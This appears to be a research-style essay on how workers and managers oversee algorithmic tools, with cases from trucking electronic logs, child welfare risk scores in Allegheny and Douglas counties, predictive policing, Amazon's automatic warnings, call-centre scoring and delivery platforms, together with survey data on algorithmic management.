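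Over the same period, single-truck companies' violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26 per cent. Crashes did not fall. Heavy Duty Trucking gives the study's estimates as crash increases of 11.6 per cent for independent owner-operators and 9 per cent for companies with 2 to 20 trucks, but the University of Arkansas says only that small carriers' crashes may have increased.

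Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", meaning that people commit fewer of the offences under watch and more of the others. For example, a driver who averages 55 miles an hour needs 12 hours to cover 660 miles. He could write down 11 hours in a paper log, but with an ELD he has to average 60 miles an hour or stop short of his destination. Scott told FreightWaves, in *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, that drivers had become less productive under the mandate and had to try to work faster.

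The increase in unsafe driving is better established than the increase in crashes, which are rarer and have many causes. Eight very large companies are also an imperfect comparison for thousands of very small ones, since a change in freight demand could affect the two groups differently. The data on hours violations include only those that inspectors found. If inspectors checked ELDs less thoroughly than paper logs, as Levy found, the real improvement was smaller than 43 per cent. But paper logs also hid many violations that an ELD would reveal, which would make the real improvement larger.

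A separate comparison of road deaths before and after the mandate also found no reduction and a possible increase. Levy told Odd Lots that deaths in truck crashes reached a 30-year high in the year after the mandate, though a national total can't show what caused the rise. She also points out that the government suspended some hours rules during the pandemic without any increase in accidents. Fewer cars were on the road then, so this is weak evidence that the rules are unnecessary.

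Electronic logs do not necessarily make driving more dangerous. Levy cites experiments in which companies introduced ELDs alongside different programmes on pay and workplace culture and got different results. Some firms that wanted to keep good drivers chose not to collect everything their systems could record. The logs can also help drivers by showing how long customers keep them waiting. The trucker who interviewed Levy for Overdrive said he had received about seven raises since electronic logs arrived, and he regarded the logs as neither all good nor all bad.

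### Cameras that judge whether a driver is tired

An ELD measures time, which is only loosely related to fatigue. Some driver-facing cameras use AI to look for more direct signs, such as fluttering eyelids or a nodding head, and can alert the office. Other companies use wearable devices that measure heart rate or brain waves. These more direct measures of fatigue are the best safety argument for closer monitoring. The driver in the *Land Line* exchange had only his word to counter the number of hours he had left, and a fatigue alert might have given him evidence.

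Recording speed and braking could also discourage the offences that increased after the mandate. Scott and colleagues advise managers to watch for drivers who accumulate unsafe driving violations. But if the company doesn't change pay or delivery times, drivers may save time in ways it still can't see, such as shortening vehicle inspections or logging them as rest.

Neither Levy's fieldwork nor the mandate study measured whether AI cameras prevent crashes. Insurers have money at stake, but the ones Levy encountered offered discounts merely for access to a truck's data. She had not yet seen the data measurably affect insurance rates.

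A safety manager who reviews alerts from a fatigue camera is overseeing an AI system. Even a good camera could give her mostly false alerts, because drivers are rarely drowsy. Suppose the camera examines 10,050 short stretches of driving and the driver is drowsy in 50 of them. If it detects 90 per cent of the drowsy stretches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it produces 45 correct alerts and 100 false ones. A manager who judged every alert correctly would agree with only 31 per cent of them. If her company expected her to agree with 90 per cent, she would have to blame drivers for about 85 false alerts.

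Keeping records of a reviewer's decisions could make her more likely to confirm alerts or more likely to dismiss them. If she dismisses an alert and the driver later crashes, the file will show that she saw the warning, so she may confirm anything doubtful. But she may dismiss an alert if confirming it takes a truck off the road and annoys the dispatcher. The company could test her judgement by mixing in video clips for which it already knows the right answer, as airports do with X-ray images.

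Parcel delivery can add another party, because the driver may work for a contractor while the company that owns the parcels sets the safety score. The contractor then has a reason to dispute alerts that lower its score, even correct ones. If a successful dispute is worth $20 to the contractor and takes $3 of staff time, it pays to dispute any alert with more than a 15 per cent chance of being overturned, including many correct ones. If the parcel company instead treats frequent disputes as a sign of a bad contractor, false alerts will go unchallenged and drivers will take the blame for them. In either case, the number of disputes would be as ambiguous as an override rate.

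### Departing from the recommended route

Route-planning software recommends the order in which a driver should make deliveries. The driver may know that a shop opens late or that a lorry blocks an alley every morning. An employer that records how closely he follows the route is using agreement monitoring, and the effect on him depends heavily on how the employer calculates his score.

A driver with 120 stops might find the tenth customer closed and move that delivery to the end of the day. If compliance is measured by counting the stops he made in their planned position, he scores 7.5 per cent, because only the first nine match and every later stop has moved up one place. He scores 98 per cent if the measure is how often he went directly from one stop to the next one on the plan, which he did 117 times out of 119.

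The driver made the same sensible override in both cases. Under the first measure, he would do better to wait outside the closed shop, or mark the parcel undeliverable and carry on. Under the second, he has little to fear from the override. A driver who doesn't know which measure his employer uses may follow the route to be safe.

The employer may also misread a departure from the planned route that saved time. Levy observes that companies use abstract data to challenge workers' accounts of local conditions because such data are measurable. The system already contains the planned route, but it includes a blocked alley only if the driver has time to report it and somebody reads the report.

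### A tired driver with two legal hours left

One case illustrates the pressures. A driver came on duty at 6 am. It is now 5 pm, and he is struggling to stay awake after nine hours of driving and two of waiting and resting. He has two hours of driving left, his destination is two hours away, and the customer expects him at 7 pm.

The law gives him a reasonable alternative. A driver may split his required rest into two periods totalling at least ten hours, as long as one lasts at least two hours and the other includes at least seven consecutive hours in the sleeper berth. Neither period then counts towards his 14 hours. He could sleep until 7 pm, arrive at 9 pm and then spend at least eight hours in the berth. If two hours of sleep would not be enough, he could stop for the night, or the dispatcher could send someone else for the load.

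| Person | What the record covers | If he drives on now | If he sleeps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Miles, which determine his pay | He earns the miles by 7 pm | He earns the same miles two hours later, with no pay for the delay |
| Dispatcher | Legal hours left and delivery times | The load arrives on time | The load is late, although the driver "had hours" |
| Safety manager | Camera alerts | She may have an alert to review | She has no alert to review |
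| Inspector | The ELD log | The drive is legal | The rest is legal |

The log looks equally good whether or not the driver sleeps. An inspector who spoke to him might notice that he was tired, but would find nothing wrong with his hours. Only the safety manager's record gives anyone a reason to prefer that the driver sleep, and only after he has begun to drive drowsily.

The driver has the most to lose from a crash and so has reason to be cautious, but he has probably driven tired before without crashing, and so have the drivers his dispatcher has dealt with. Suppose one such drive in 10,000 ends in a crash. A dispatcher who persuades five tired drivers a week to carry on would then expect one crash in about 38 years. On nearly every other drive, the driver would arrive safely and the delivery record would improve. A company with 200 such dispatchers could expect about five crashes a year,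 but it could trace them to the pressure on drivers only if someone went back through the messages to see who had said he was tired.

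## Fieldwork in child welfare, policing and public offices

Levy's interviews with truckers explain only why drivers deferred to a number on a screen, and court records show only how often judges followed a recommendation. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers collect both kinds of evidence at its child abuse hotline. Several teams analysed the staff's decisions, and one also sat beside them as they worked.

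### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family in county databases and recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which opens an investigation, or screen it out. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse, so staff have a choice mainly in cases of suspected neglect.

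Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has used county records, including earlier reports, criminal history and mental health treatment, to give staff a risk score from 1 to 20. For each child, the first version predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the county would remove the child from home within two years if it did. Staff saw only the highest score for any child in the report. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department explains that later versions predict removal alone, because a high chance of another report could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

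The call screener and the supervisor see the score, but the caseworker who visits the family does not. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" screen-in flag. A supervisor can override the flag but must document the reason, while agreeing with it requires no explanation. In the tool's first two years, about 29 per cent of the children whose cases were open to judgement received a flag.

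### Monthly reviews of overrides

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline. Several felt they should not disagree with the score too often. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the flag. Staff did not know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but sensed that they had exceeded it in some months.

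One supervisor said in an interview that "someone's watching" to make sure most of the flagged cases went to investigation. When a report had a high score but a minor allegation, screeners would ask whether they had to recommend an investigation. The person helping them was cautious because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some staff said they sometimes agreed with the score against their own judgement.

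This is direct testimony that monitoring how often overseers agree with an AI can lead them to defer to it. The missing limit may have made the effect stronger, because a supervisor who knows she may override 25 flags in 100 can use all 25, while one who has to guess may stop at 15 to be safe.

Supervisors also faced pressure in the other direction from caseworkers, who have to carry out every investigation. Some complained when a supervisor opened one that seemed unnecessary, and because caseworkers could not see the score, the supervisor had trouble explaining the decision. Kawakami and colleagues watched one supervisor screen out a case with a score of 13 partly to avoid burdening caseworkers. A call screener guessed that the county would need at least 50 per cent more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool.

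The county told staff little about how the score worked because the tool's designers feared they would manipulate the inputs. Staff investigated for themselves by guessing scores before seeing them, and sometimes by calculating a score with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Kawakami and colleagues describe this mainly as an effort to understand the tool. But one participant also spoke of not wanting to "go super crazy on allegations" when choosing categories that might unfairly raise the score. Unlike an override, choosing categories more sparingly would not have appeared in the monthly figures.

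These accounts come from 13 people in one office, and the researchers did not count how many decisions the pressure changed. But staff believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. They attributed this partly to getting used to it and partly to no longer expecting their feedback to improve it.

### Written reasons as a price on disagreement

The rule that staff must explain overrides but not agreement increases *k*, the burden of an override in the earlier model. Suppose a supervisor reviews 40 flagged reports in a week and thinks that ten of them need no investigation. If each explanation takes six minutes, overriding those ten flags takes her an hour longer than accepting all 40.

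The county could instead ask for a two-minute note on every flagged report, whichever way she decided. The notes would take 80 minutes a week, so total paperwork would increase, but she would save no time by agreeing with the flag. She would also have to think of a reason for each investigation, which might expose some she could not justify.

The one-sided rule can be defended. The designers wanted the extra step to make staff reflect, and a supervisor who has to write an explanation will probably drop the overrides she is least sure about. Also, a needless investigation burdens a family, but a missed danger can end in a child's death. If wrongly closing a case does four times as much harm as wrongly investigating one, a supervisor should override the flag only when she is more than 80 per cent sure that the family needs no investigation. In that case, the county should want supervisors to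 be somewhat reluctant to override.

The written reasons would serve this purpose better if somebody used them. Staff were also supposed to use the same text box to report errors in the score, but supervisors and screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they often heard nothing back or received an explanation of why the score was right. They found the writing tedious and saw no value in it. For them, the rule had made disagreeing more work and prompted little of the reflection that was meant to justify it.

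### What staff did when the score was wrong

A software fault made it possible to test how far the staff deferred to the tool. After the launch, database queries sometimes returned zero for information that was in a family's record, so the score shown was often too low. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records themselves. Researchers later recalculated the scores.

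De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the corrected ones for the period up to December 2017. Staff did not follow the displayed score blindly, which would have meant investigating cases with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not the score was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. More than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to open a case and offer services, compared with 15 per cent in the second.

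Staff also overrode 43 per cent of the wrong flags, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. They screened in 57 per cent of the wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged cases.

A later version of the paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), adjusted for the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener. The evidence that staff corrected low scores held up, but the evidence on wrong flags became less reassuring. Wrongly flagged cases had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated as similar cases without a flag, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. However, only 41 cases had a wrong flag, and the increase in odds did not meet the researchers' strict standard of statistical significance.

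The two findings on flags are compatible. Staff may have noticed that a wrongly flagged family was safer than most flagged families, yet still investigated it more readily than they would have without the flag. If so, they partly deferred to the flag, at the stage where overriding was hardest.

Other figures suggest that the flag was not the main influence. Among cases whose corrected score called for a flag, the share that staff investigated rose from 65 per cent before the tool to 77 per cent afterwards. The share was about the same whether the flag appeared or the fault hid it. When the flag was hidden, the displayed score was usually still fairly high, so staff may have responded to the score or to the family's history.

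All these comparisons are limited because the fault affected families with something in their records for the software to miss, and those families may have been at greater risk than others with the same corrected score. But if staff were responding to that greater risk, they had to look beyond the displayed score to notice it, so the comparisons are still evidence against the claim that staff deferred blindly.

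Staff had several advantages in finding errors. They spoke to the caller, had the original records, and spent an average of 25 to 35 minutes on each call and its report. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found that newer screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than those of screeners who had worked without it. But they found no evidence that experienced screeners were better at compensating for the fault.

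Newer staff may therefore defer more without being worse at recognising errors. They may have learned to treat the score as a normal part of the evidence, or may feel less able to disagree with it. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations and does not measure whose decisions were better.

The records and the interviews also come from different years. The evidence on the scoring fault ends in July 2018, while Kawakami and colleagues did their fieldwork when the tool was about five years old. Staff may have corrected the tool freely at first and become more cautious as monthly reviews and unanswered feedback accumulated. Estimates of how often staff overrode the flag in the early years differ because the studies count cases differently, but the lowest is about a fifth, so pressure from management had not produced blind deference by then.

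### Overrides and racial disparities

An employer that wanted fewer overrides in Allegheny would also have to consider which families those overrides affected. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) used the corrected scores to compare the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more.

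| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Staff departed from the hypothetical policy for more than a third of the children in each group. For Black children, they more often screened out a child whom the policy would have investigated (about 22 per cent of all Black children) than investigated one whom it would have screened out (about 13 per cent). For white children, the figures were about 18 and 20 per cent. The tool's gap is unusually large at the cut-off of 15, but the staff's gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 upwards.

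According to Fogliato and colleagues, staff achieved this by taking account of information that the score left out, not by applying a different standard to the score for each race. In the interviews, staff said that a family could get a high score because it had often used public services or because estranged parents kept reporting each other. They discounted the score when they thought this had happened.

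A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better. The tool predicted removals and repeat reports more accurately than staff did, but it was designed to predict them, while staff were mainly trying to decide whether a child was safe now. Removal is also an awkward measure of whether an investigation was necessary, because the county is more likely to remove a child whose family it has investigated. If Allegheny judged its staff by how well they predicted removals, it could penalise them for focusing on a child's immediate safety, as their job requires.

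In *Better Together?* (2025), Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report a field experiment with hundreds of child protection workers who used an algorithm in real time. They conclude that human oversight can make decisions more efficient and more equitable.

### Scores without a mandatory flag

Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, used a similar score under much looser rules. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the score. Because the meetings were recorded, the researchers did not have to rely on caseworkers' memories of their reasons.

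A team read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and made a first decision. It opened the score only after that, and had to consider it before making a final decision. Teams learned in training that no score required a particular action. They spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report.

Caseworkers welcomed scores that confirmed what they had already decided. They paid most attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. The team had to either investigate or close the case, and a middling score favoured neither option. One caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant.

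When a score contradicted them, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the score. They argued that it gave too much weight to old reports, or that it could not take account of a recent divorce or an injury described in the current report. They were partly right, since the tool did not use the current report. But the researchers never saw anyone criticise a score that agreed with the team, and checking only the scores that disagree misses cases where the team and the tool are both wrong.

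High scores changed only two decisions. In one, a team had decided to close a case of alleged physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered injuries it could not explain. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already investigating the family. Both teams became more cautious, as the earlier models predict when the error people fear most is missing a danger.

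Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association across the reports between the score and the decision to investigate. But the sample was small, and their estimate is compatible with a ten-point rise in the score increasing the odds of an investigation by almost 80 per cent.

| | Allegheny County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A screener recommends and a supervisor decides | A team decides by consensus |
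| What a very high score requires | An investigation, unless a supervisor overrides the flag | Nothing beyond considering the score |
| What disagreement involves | A written reason and a place in the monthly figures | An explanation to colleagues in the room |
| What changed | Staff investigated more high-scoring cases and fewer others | High scores changed two decisions |

The contrast suggests that a score has more influence when an employer attaches a procedure to it. It can't prove this, because the counties also differed in their staff, their cases and how long they had used their tools. Douglas County's tool was new when the researchers made their recordings. One team there worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a case "because of the score", so even a score with no formal force could create some pressure.

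Even a score of 20 meant only a 35 per cent chance that the county would remove the child within two years, so teams could reasonably close some of these cases despite the score, particularly if another agency was already helping the family. Low deference in Douglas County may reflect sound judgement in some cases and a reluctance to reconsider in others, but the transcripts do not show which decisions turned out well.

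### Police and court staff who object to being tracked

Eiermann and colleagues found no organised or principled resistance in Douglas County. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), the sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin report that police officers and legal professionals did resist predictive algorithms, which they resented because they feared losing their skills and being monitored more closely by managers. Both groups delayed or avoided using the software (foot-dragging) and made the data less useful to whoever wanted to monitor them (data obfuscation).

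Fear of surveillance can therefore make people defer less. An officer who thinks her superiors use predictions to check where she has been has a reason to reject them, however accurate they are. If the department then records how long officers spend in each predicted area, she can park in one and do her paperwork. The log will record that she followed the software, although she did not use the prediction for police work.

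*The uberization of policing*, a study of police use of predictive technology, likewise describes officers asserting control over how far they trust and use predictions. Some of that may be good oversight. An officer who ignores a prediction because she knows the market it refers to has closed is overseeing the system properly, but her manager may see the same record for her as for a colleague who simply dislikes the system.

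Arrest records don't easily show whether an officer was right to follow predictive software. *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing*, a University of Texas at Austin account of Brayne's research, explains that officers make more arrests where they patrol more, while suspicious activity elsewhere goes unnoticed. If an officer follows a prediction and makes an arrest, the software appears to have been right. If she goes elsewhere, nobody learns what she would have found in the predicted area. Judging officers by their recorded results would therefore tend to reward them for following the software, even if its predictions were no better than their own.

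Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive technology moves discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, where people are less accountable for it. The Allegheny employee who used allegation categories sparingly may be a small example. If a manager made overrides harder, staff could override less often but exercise the same judgement earlier, when they entered the data.

Child welfare workers have exercised similar discretion when software monitored them directly. Maschke (2026), in *Discretion in Fidelity Practice*, studied a nonprofit organisation that used AI to record counselling sessions and report how closely workers followed an approved method. Federal funding depended on showing that they followed it, but workers could often choose which sessions to record. Some picked talkative clients, who would give the software plenty to assess. Others picked sessions with little sensitive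 content, to protect the client's privacy and trust. Some recorded whichever session came just before a deadline.

Maschke's analysis is preliminary, but these choices about which sessions to record make the reports hard to interpret. If a worker records only her easiest sessions, a high score is weak evidence of how she handles a client in crisis. But she may have had a good professional reason not to record that client. If the employer recorded every session, it would get a more representative sample, but clients might tell their counsellors less.

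### Why staff defer in one office and resist in another

Professional standing probably accounts for some of these differences. Kentucky's judges often departed from official recommendations without obvious consequences. Child welfare caseworkers in the United States average less than two years in their posts, according to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that short tenure and a weak institutional position may explain why caseworkers did not openly resist. A recent arrival may find it easier to leave than to fight the software. Allegheny's newer screeners agreed more closely with the score, which fits this explanation, but the reason may simply be that they had never done the job without it.

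Caseworkers in Douglas County felt free to disregard the software's score. They had no more power than caseworkers elsewhere, but they decided as a group, so disagreeing with the software did not single anyone out. In Allegheny, a particular supervisor was responsible for each override. Colleagues deciding together can talk one another out of a useful warning, but group decisions make it harder for an employer to punish an individual for dissent.

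A manager's attitude can matter more than a formal right to override. In the Polish job centres, some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Allegheny, the right belonged to supervisors, who helped screeners use it even while they worried about the analytics team.

Time also affects whether overseers defer. The Polish advisers had heavy workloads, while Allegheny's screeners usually had time to consult the records behind a score. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha spent two years at another child welfare agency and found that algorithms created extra work for caseworkers, who had to repair the disruption that faulty tools caused, with limited time and under pressure from the organisation. An overseer in that position may accept a doubtful score because correcting it would take time she needs for another family.

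In Allegheny, a heavy caseload could also encourage overrides, because each accepted flag gave a caseworker another family to investigate. Caseworkers' complaints about the extra work partly offset the pressure from the analytics team. If the county hired enough caseworkers to end those complaints, its supervisors would have one less reason to question a high score.

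## Surveys and interviews on algorithmic management

Line managers often oversee software that evaluates their staff. The software may score phone calls, rank a team or issue a warning to someone who has fallen behind, and the manager may be able to correct the score or cancel the warning. This is part of algorithmic management, in which software does some or all of a manager's work of assigning, tracking, evaluating or disciplining staff. The manager usually has her own targets, and cancelling many warnings could make her look lenient.

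### Amazon's automatic warnings

In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon described one such system in a letter to the US National Labor Relations Board, after a worker complained about his dismissal from the company's Baltimore warehouse. She wrote that the system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity without input from supervisors" (Lecher, 2019, *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*). Six written warnings within 12 months, or two final ones, triggered a termination notice, according to a passage of the letter printed by the NZ Herald. The warehouse dismissed around 300 full-time workers, roughly a tenth of its workforce, for inefficiency in about a year, according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*.

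Amazon denied that an automatic system fires its employees and said supervisors could override the process. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* adds that the company called its lawyer's statements an error and was trying to correct the record. In KUOW's account, managers asked workers about unexplained absences every day and could stop a warning if satisfied with the answer. The disagreement was therefore mainly about the last step, when enough warnings lead to termination.

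A check at the termination stage would come late. If one warning in ten were unjustified and these mistakes fell at random, about 47 per cent of workers with six warnings would have at least one that a manager should have stopped. A supervisor who first opens the file when the termination notice arrives may be unable to tell which warning was unjustified, because a slow hour several months earlier leaves little evidence apart from the recorded number.

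The public dispute was about whether supervisors could override the system. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) comes closer to showing how often they did, using court papers from another case. In the year to April 2020, Amazon issued more than 13,000 warnings, suspensions and dismissals at a Staten Island warehouse with about 5,300 employees (roughly 2.5 per employee). It issued more than 15,000 at a New Jersey warehouse with about 4,200 employees (3.6 per employee) and more than 5,000 at a Connecticut warehouse with about 4,800 (1 per employee). Connecticut's rate may be lower because supervisors there cancelled more warnings, but easier work, lower staff turnover or better attendance could also explain it.

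Some individual notices look like good candidates for an override. One New Jersey worker who had beaten his target for weeks received a warning that mentioned possible termination when his rate dipped to 164 items an hour, against a target of about 175. Amazon told Reuters that such write-ups did not reflect its current policies and that some managers had wrongly disciplined workers instead of coaching them, so by the company's own account managers had a choice. In Connecticut, a manager emailed human resources three times to press for discipline against a worker who had sworn during an argument.

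In June 2021, Amazon said it had begun averaging workers' inactive time over a longer period before raising it with them. This should prevent some warnings about a single slow spell without a supervisor having to cancel them.

### The OECD's survey of managers

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries what software their firms used. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the results, as part of a research programme that the German labour ministry supports. According to Stan's *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (2026), the polling company Ipsos carried out the survey between June and August 2024 in workplaces with at least 20 people.

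| Firms that use software to | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The figures for sanctions come from Stan's article. The OECD's summary gives only a six-country average of 14 per cent, which matches Stan's figures if each country counts equally.

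The OECD defines algorithmic management broadly. The software need not use AI, and it may only collect data about workers or automate part of a task. A firm that uses software to sanction staff might therefore let the program send warnings by itself or have it draft them for a manager to approve. The manager is an overseer from the start only in the second case, so the 67 per cent figure doesn't measure how many American managers have this role.

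Stan reports that the OECD attributes the gap between the US and Europe to regulation. In its summary, the OECD more cautiously suggests that regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and consultation between them could all explain why firms avoid the more sensitive tools. Among firms that used no algorithmic management, cost was the most common reason everywhere. The second most common was staff resistance in Europe and Japan, and a lack of skills in the US. Workers' objections, as well as the law, may therefore be limiting these tools in Europe.

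Sixty per cent of managers who used the tools said their decisions had improved, which the OECD links to more information, greater speed and more autonomy. The gain in autonomy is evidence against the idea that such software generally restricts managers. But a manager might feel more autonomous because she no longer has to ask another department for figures, and still hesitate to cancel a warning. The managers were also judging their own decisions. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, the hiring managers who most often overruled a test presumably thought they were choosing well too.

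Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used algorithmic management tools reported at least one problem. Twenty-eight per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent said they could not follow the software's logic. A manager who doesn't know who will be held accountable has to guess how much blame each kind of error would bring her, and the survey doesn't show which kind managers expect to bring more. A manager who can't follow the software's logic is also less likely to find an error when she checks its output, so she has less reason to check.

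Almost 90 per cent of managers said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. Almost two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers or their representatives. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, objects in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that these consultations were mainly with managers. The OECD says more research is needed on whether the safeguards work.

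### What European workers report

The AIM-WORK survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre covered more than 70,000 workers in all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. The Centre found that digital monitoring was common, particularly of working hours and of when people entered or left the workplace. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that software automatically allocated working time for 24 per cent of workers, and that 12 per cent said their employer monitored their calls or emails.

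That 12 per cent is twice the share of European firms that, according to Stan, told the OECD they monitored the content or tone of conversations. The two figures are compatible. Large firms employ more people, so if they are more likely to monitor calls, the share of workers affected will be higher than the share of firms. An employer can also record who called whom without analysing what they said, and the two surveys covered different countries.

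Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), in a paper for the Joint Research Centre, argue that treating digital monitoring as just a part of algorithmic management hides an important source of strain on workers. The distinction also matters for oversight, because a survey that combines the two can't show whether monitoring affects how a manager treats an automated score. A manager may review scores without anyone recording what she does with them, or her employer may track her closely even if she has no software to oversee.

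A survey by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, and the European Labour Authority found higher figures among online platform workers, such as freelance software developers and teachers. Three-quarters reported constant time tracking, two-thirds said someone monitored their communications and half were under screen surveillance, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026). *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026), by the managers' association CEC European Managers, presents the results as evidence about working life across Europe, which a survey of platform workers can't support. The association also argues that managers remain responsible for the effects of automated systems, though 28 per cent of respondents in the OECD survey found accountability unclear.

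### Correcting scores in call centres

In call centres, software can change a manager's role from judging the work to judging a score. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of each agent's calls, whereas AI can now analyse every call. In principle this is fairer, because one bad call in a small sample no longer counts for so much. But a supervisor with 15 agents who each take 50 calls a day can't listen to all 750, so she will probably hear only the ones that the software or an agent flags.

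Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives in eight British call centres. They found that 81.3 per cent of agents were constantly recorded, and that some workers' scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Employers and suppliers typically said the software analysed only the technical content of a call. Many representatives doubted this and suspected that the software might penalise some accents or put neurodiverse workers at a disadvantage. The interviews can't show whether it did, which would require comparing the scores with independent ratings of the same calls.

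For an agent who normally receives £200 a month in variable pay, the 40 per cent that could depend on these scores would be £80. This gives agents a strong reason to challenge low scores. In some centres they could ask a manager to review a score, but in others a review was hard to get. Many managers had only a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked, so even a manager with time to listen to a call might not know why its score was low.

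Workers felt less negative about the software where managers could change scores. The corrections may well explain this, but an employer that allows them may also treat its staff better in other ways. The finding also concerns how fair the process seemed, not how well managers checked the software. Workers might like a manager who raised every disputed score without listening to the call.

If agents ask for reviews only of low scores, nearly all of the managers' corrections will raise the score. An employer that looked at the totals might conclude that its managers were too generous, when they had never seen the scores that were too high. It could test this by adding some high-scoring calls to the reviews without telling managers the original scores.

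### Platform managers and suspicious couriers

Managers at food and grocery delivery platforms have to decide whether unusual data mean that a courier has cheated. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) examines how platforms respond when couriers resist or game the software. It draws on 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers who had worked for ten platforms between them.

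Some couriers faked their location to get orders, or marked food as delivered when it was not. Others rejected offers until the software raised the fee. Managers seldom saw this directly. They investigated when they noticed that a courier had completed an implausible number of orders, or that several customers had complained. One would check whether the phone had been on Wi-Fi or a mobile network when the courier accepted an order. Another might ask the restaurant whether the courier had collected the food.

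A platform would usually tell the courier what it had noticed, then warn him, then block him temporarily, and finally block him for good. These steps leave time for someone to discover a mistake. But one manager described a rule that blocked couriers for a couple of hours as soon as the system detected a suspicious signal. A wrongly blocked courier would lose those hours of work before anyone could check.

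Managers' own targets affected how seriously they took warning signs. One manager who worked on fraud said the team's targets conflicted with those of the country heads, who wanted growth. Another recalled that in 2015 and 2016 the company knew about a lot of fraud, but "nobody cared about it because we were growing business". The same suspicious transaction could therefore be blocked or ignored, depending on what the company was rewarding at the time. This is unusually direct testimony that targets affect how people act on suspicious data, although here growth targets led them to ignore it instead of punishing couriers too readily.

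The platforms also changed their systems so that managers had less to investigate. One required couriers to enter a two-digit code from the customer at handover, and a manager said this cut false deliveries from about 2 per cent to a tenth of that. The code takes couriers a little longer, but it gives honest couriers proof of delivery. Other changes were less favourable to honest couriers. One platform capped fees at £45 to stop couriers from pushing up the price, and the cap applied to everyone. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers who exploit a gap in the software may help the platform to find and close it, leaving all couriers with less freedom.

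These managers were self-selected. Only nine of the 73 people who accepted the researchers' LinkedIn invitation agreed to an interview, and the researchers found the other eight managers through contacts and referrals. The interviews were also mainly about couriers' behaviour, so it is unclear how many managers felt a similar conflict between targets.

### Workers with nobody to ask

An override also requires that the worker can reach someone with the authority to make it. *Bossware Comes to California*, an October 2026 report by a coalition of research and labour groups, collects accounts from 25 workers in industries including healthcare, warehousing and software. In *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, Lansing (2026) interviewed Víctor Sánchez, director of the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, one of the groups in the coalition. Sánchez said that some workers had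 lost their jobs and had no recourse because they could not tell whom to speak to.

A manager's override rate could be low because nobody told her about the system's mistakes. The coalition campaigns for tighter rules, including a right to appeal that would go further than SB 947, California's new law against dismissal by AI alone. Its 25 accounts are useful for finding problems that an employer might not report, but they can't show how common those problems are.

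### Asking managers about overrides

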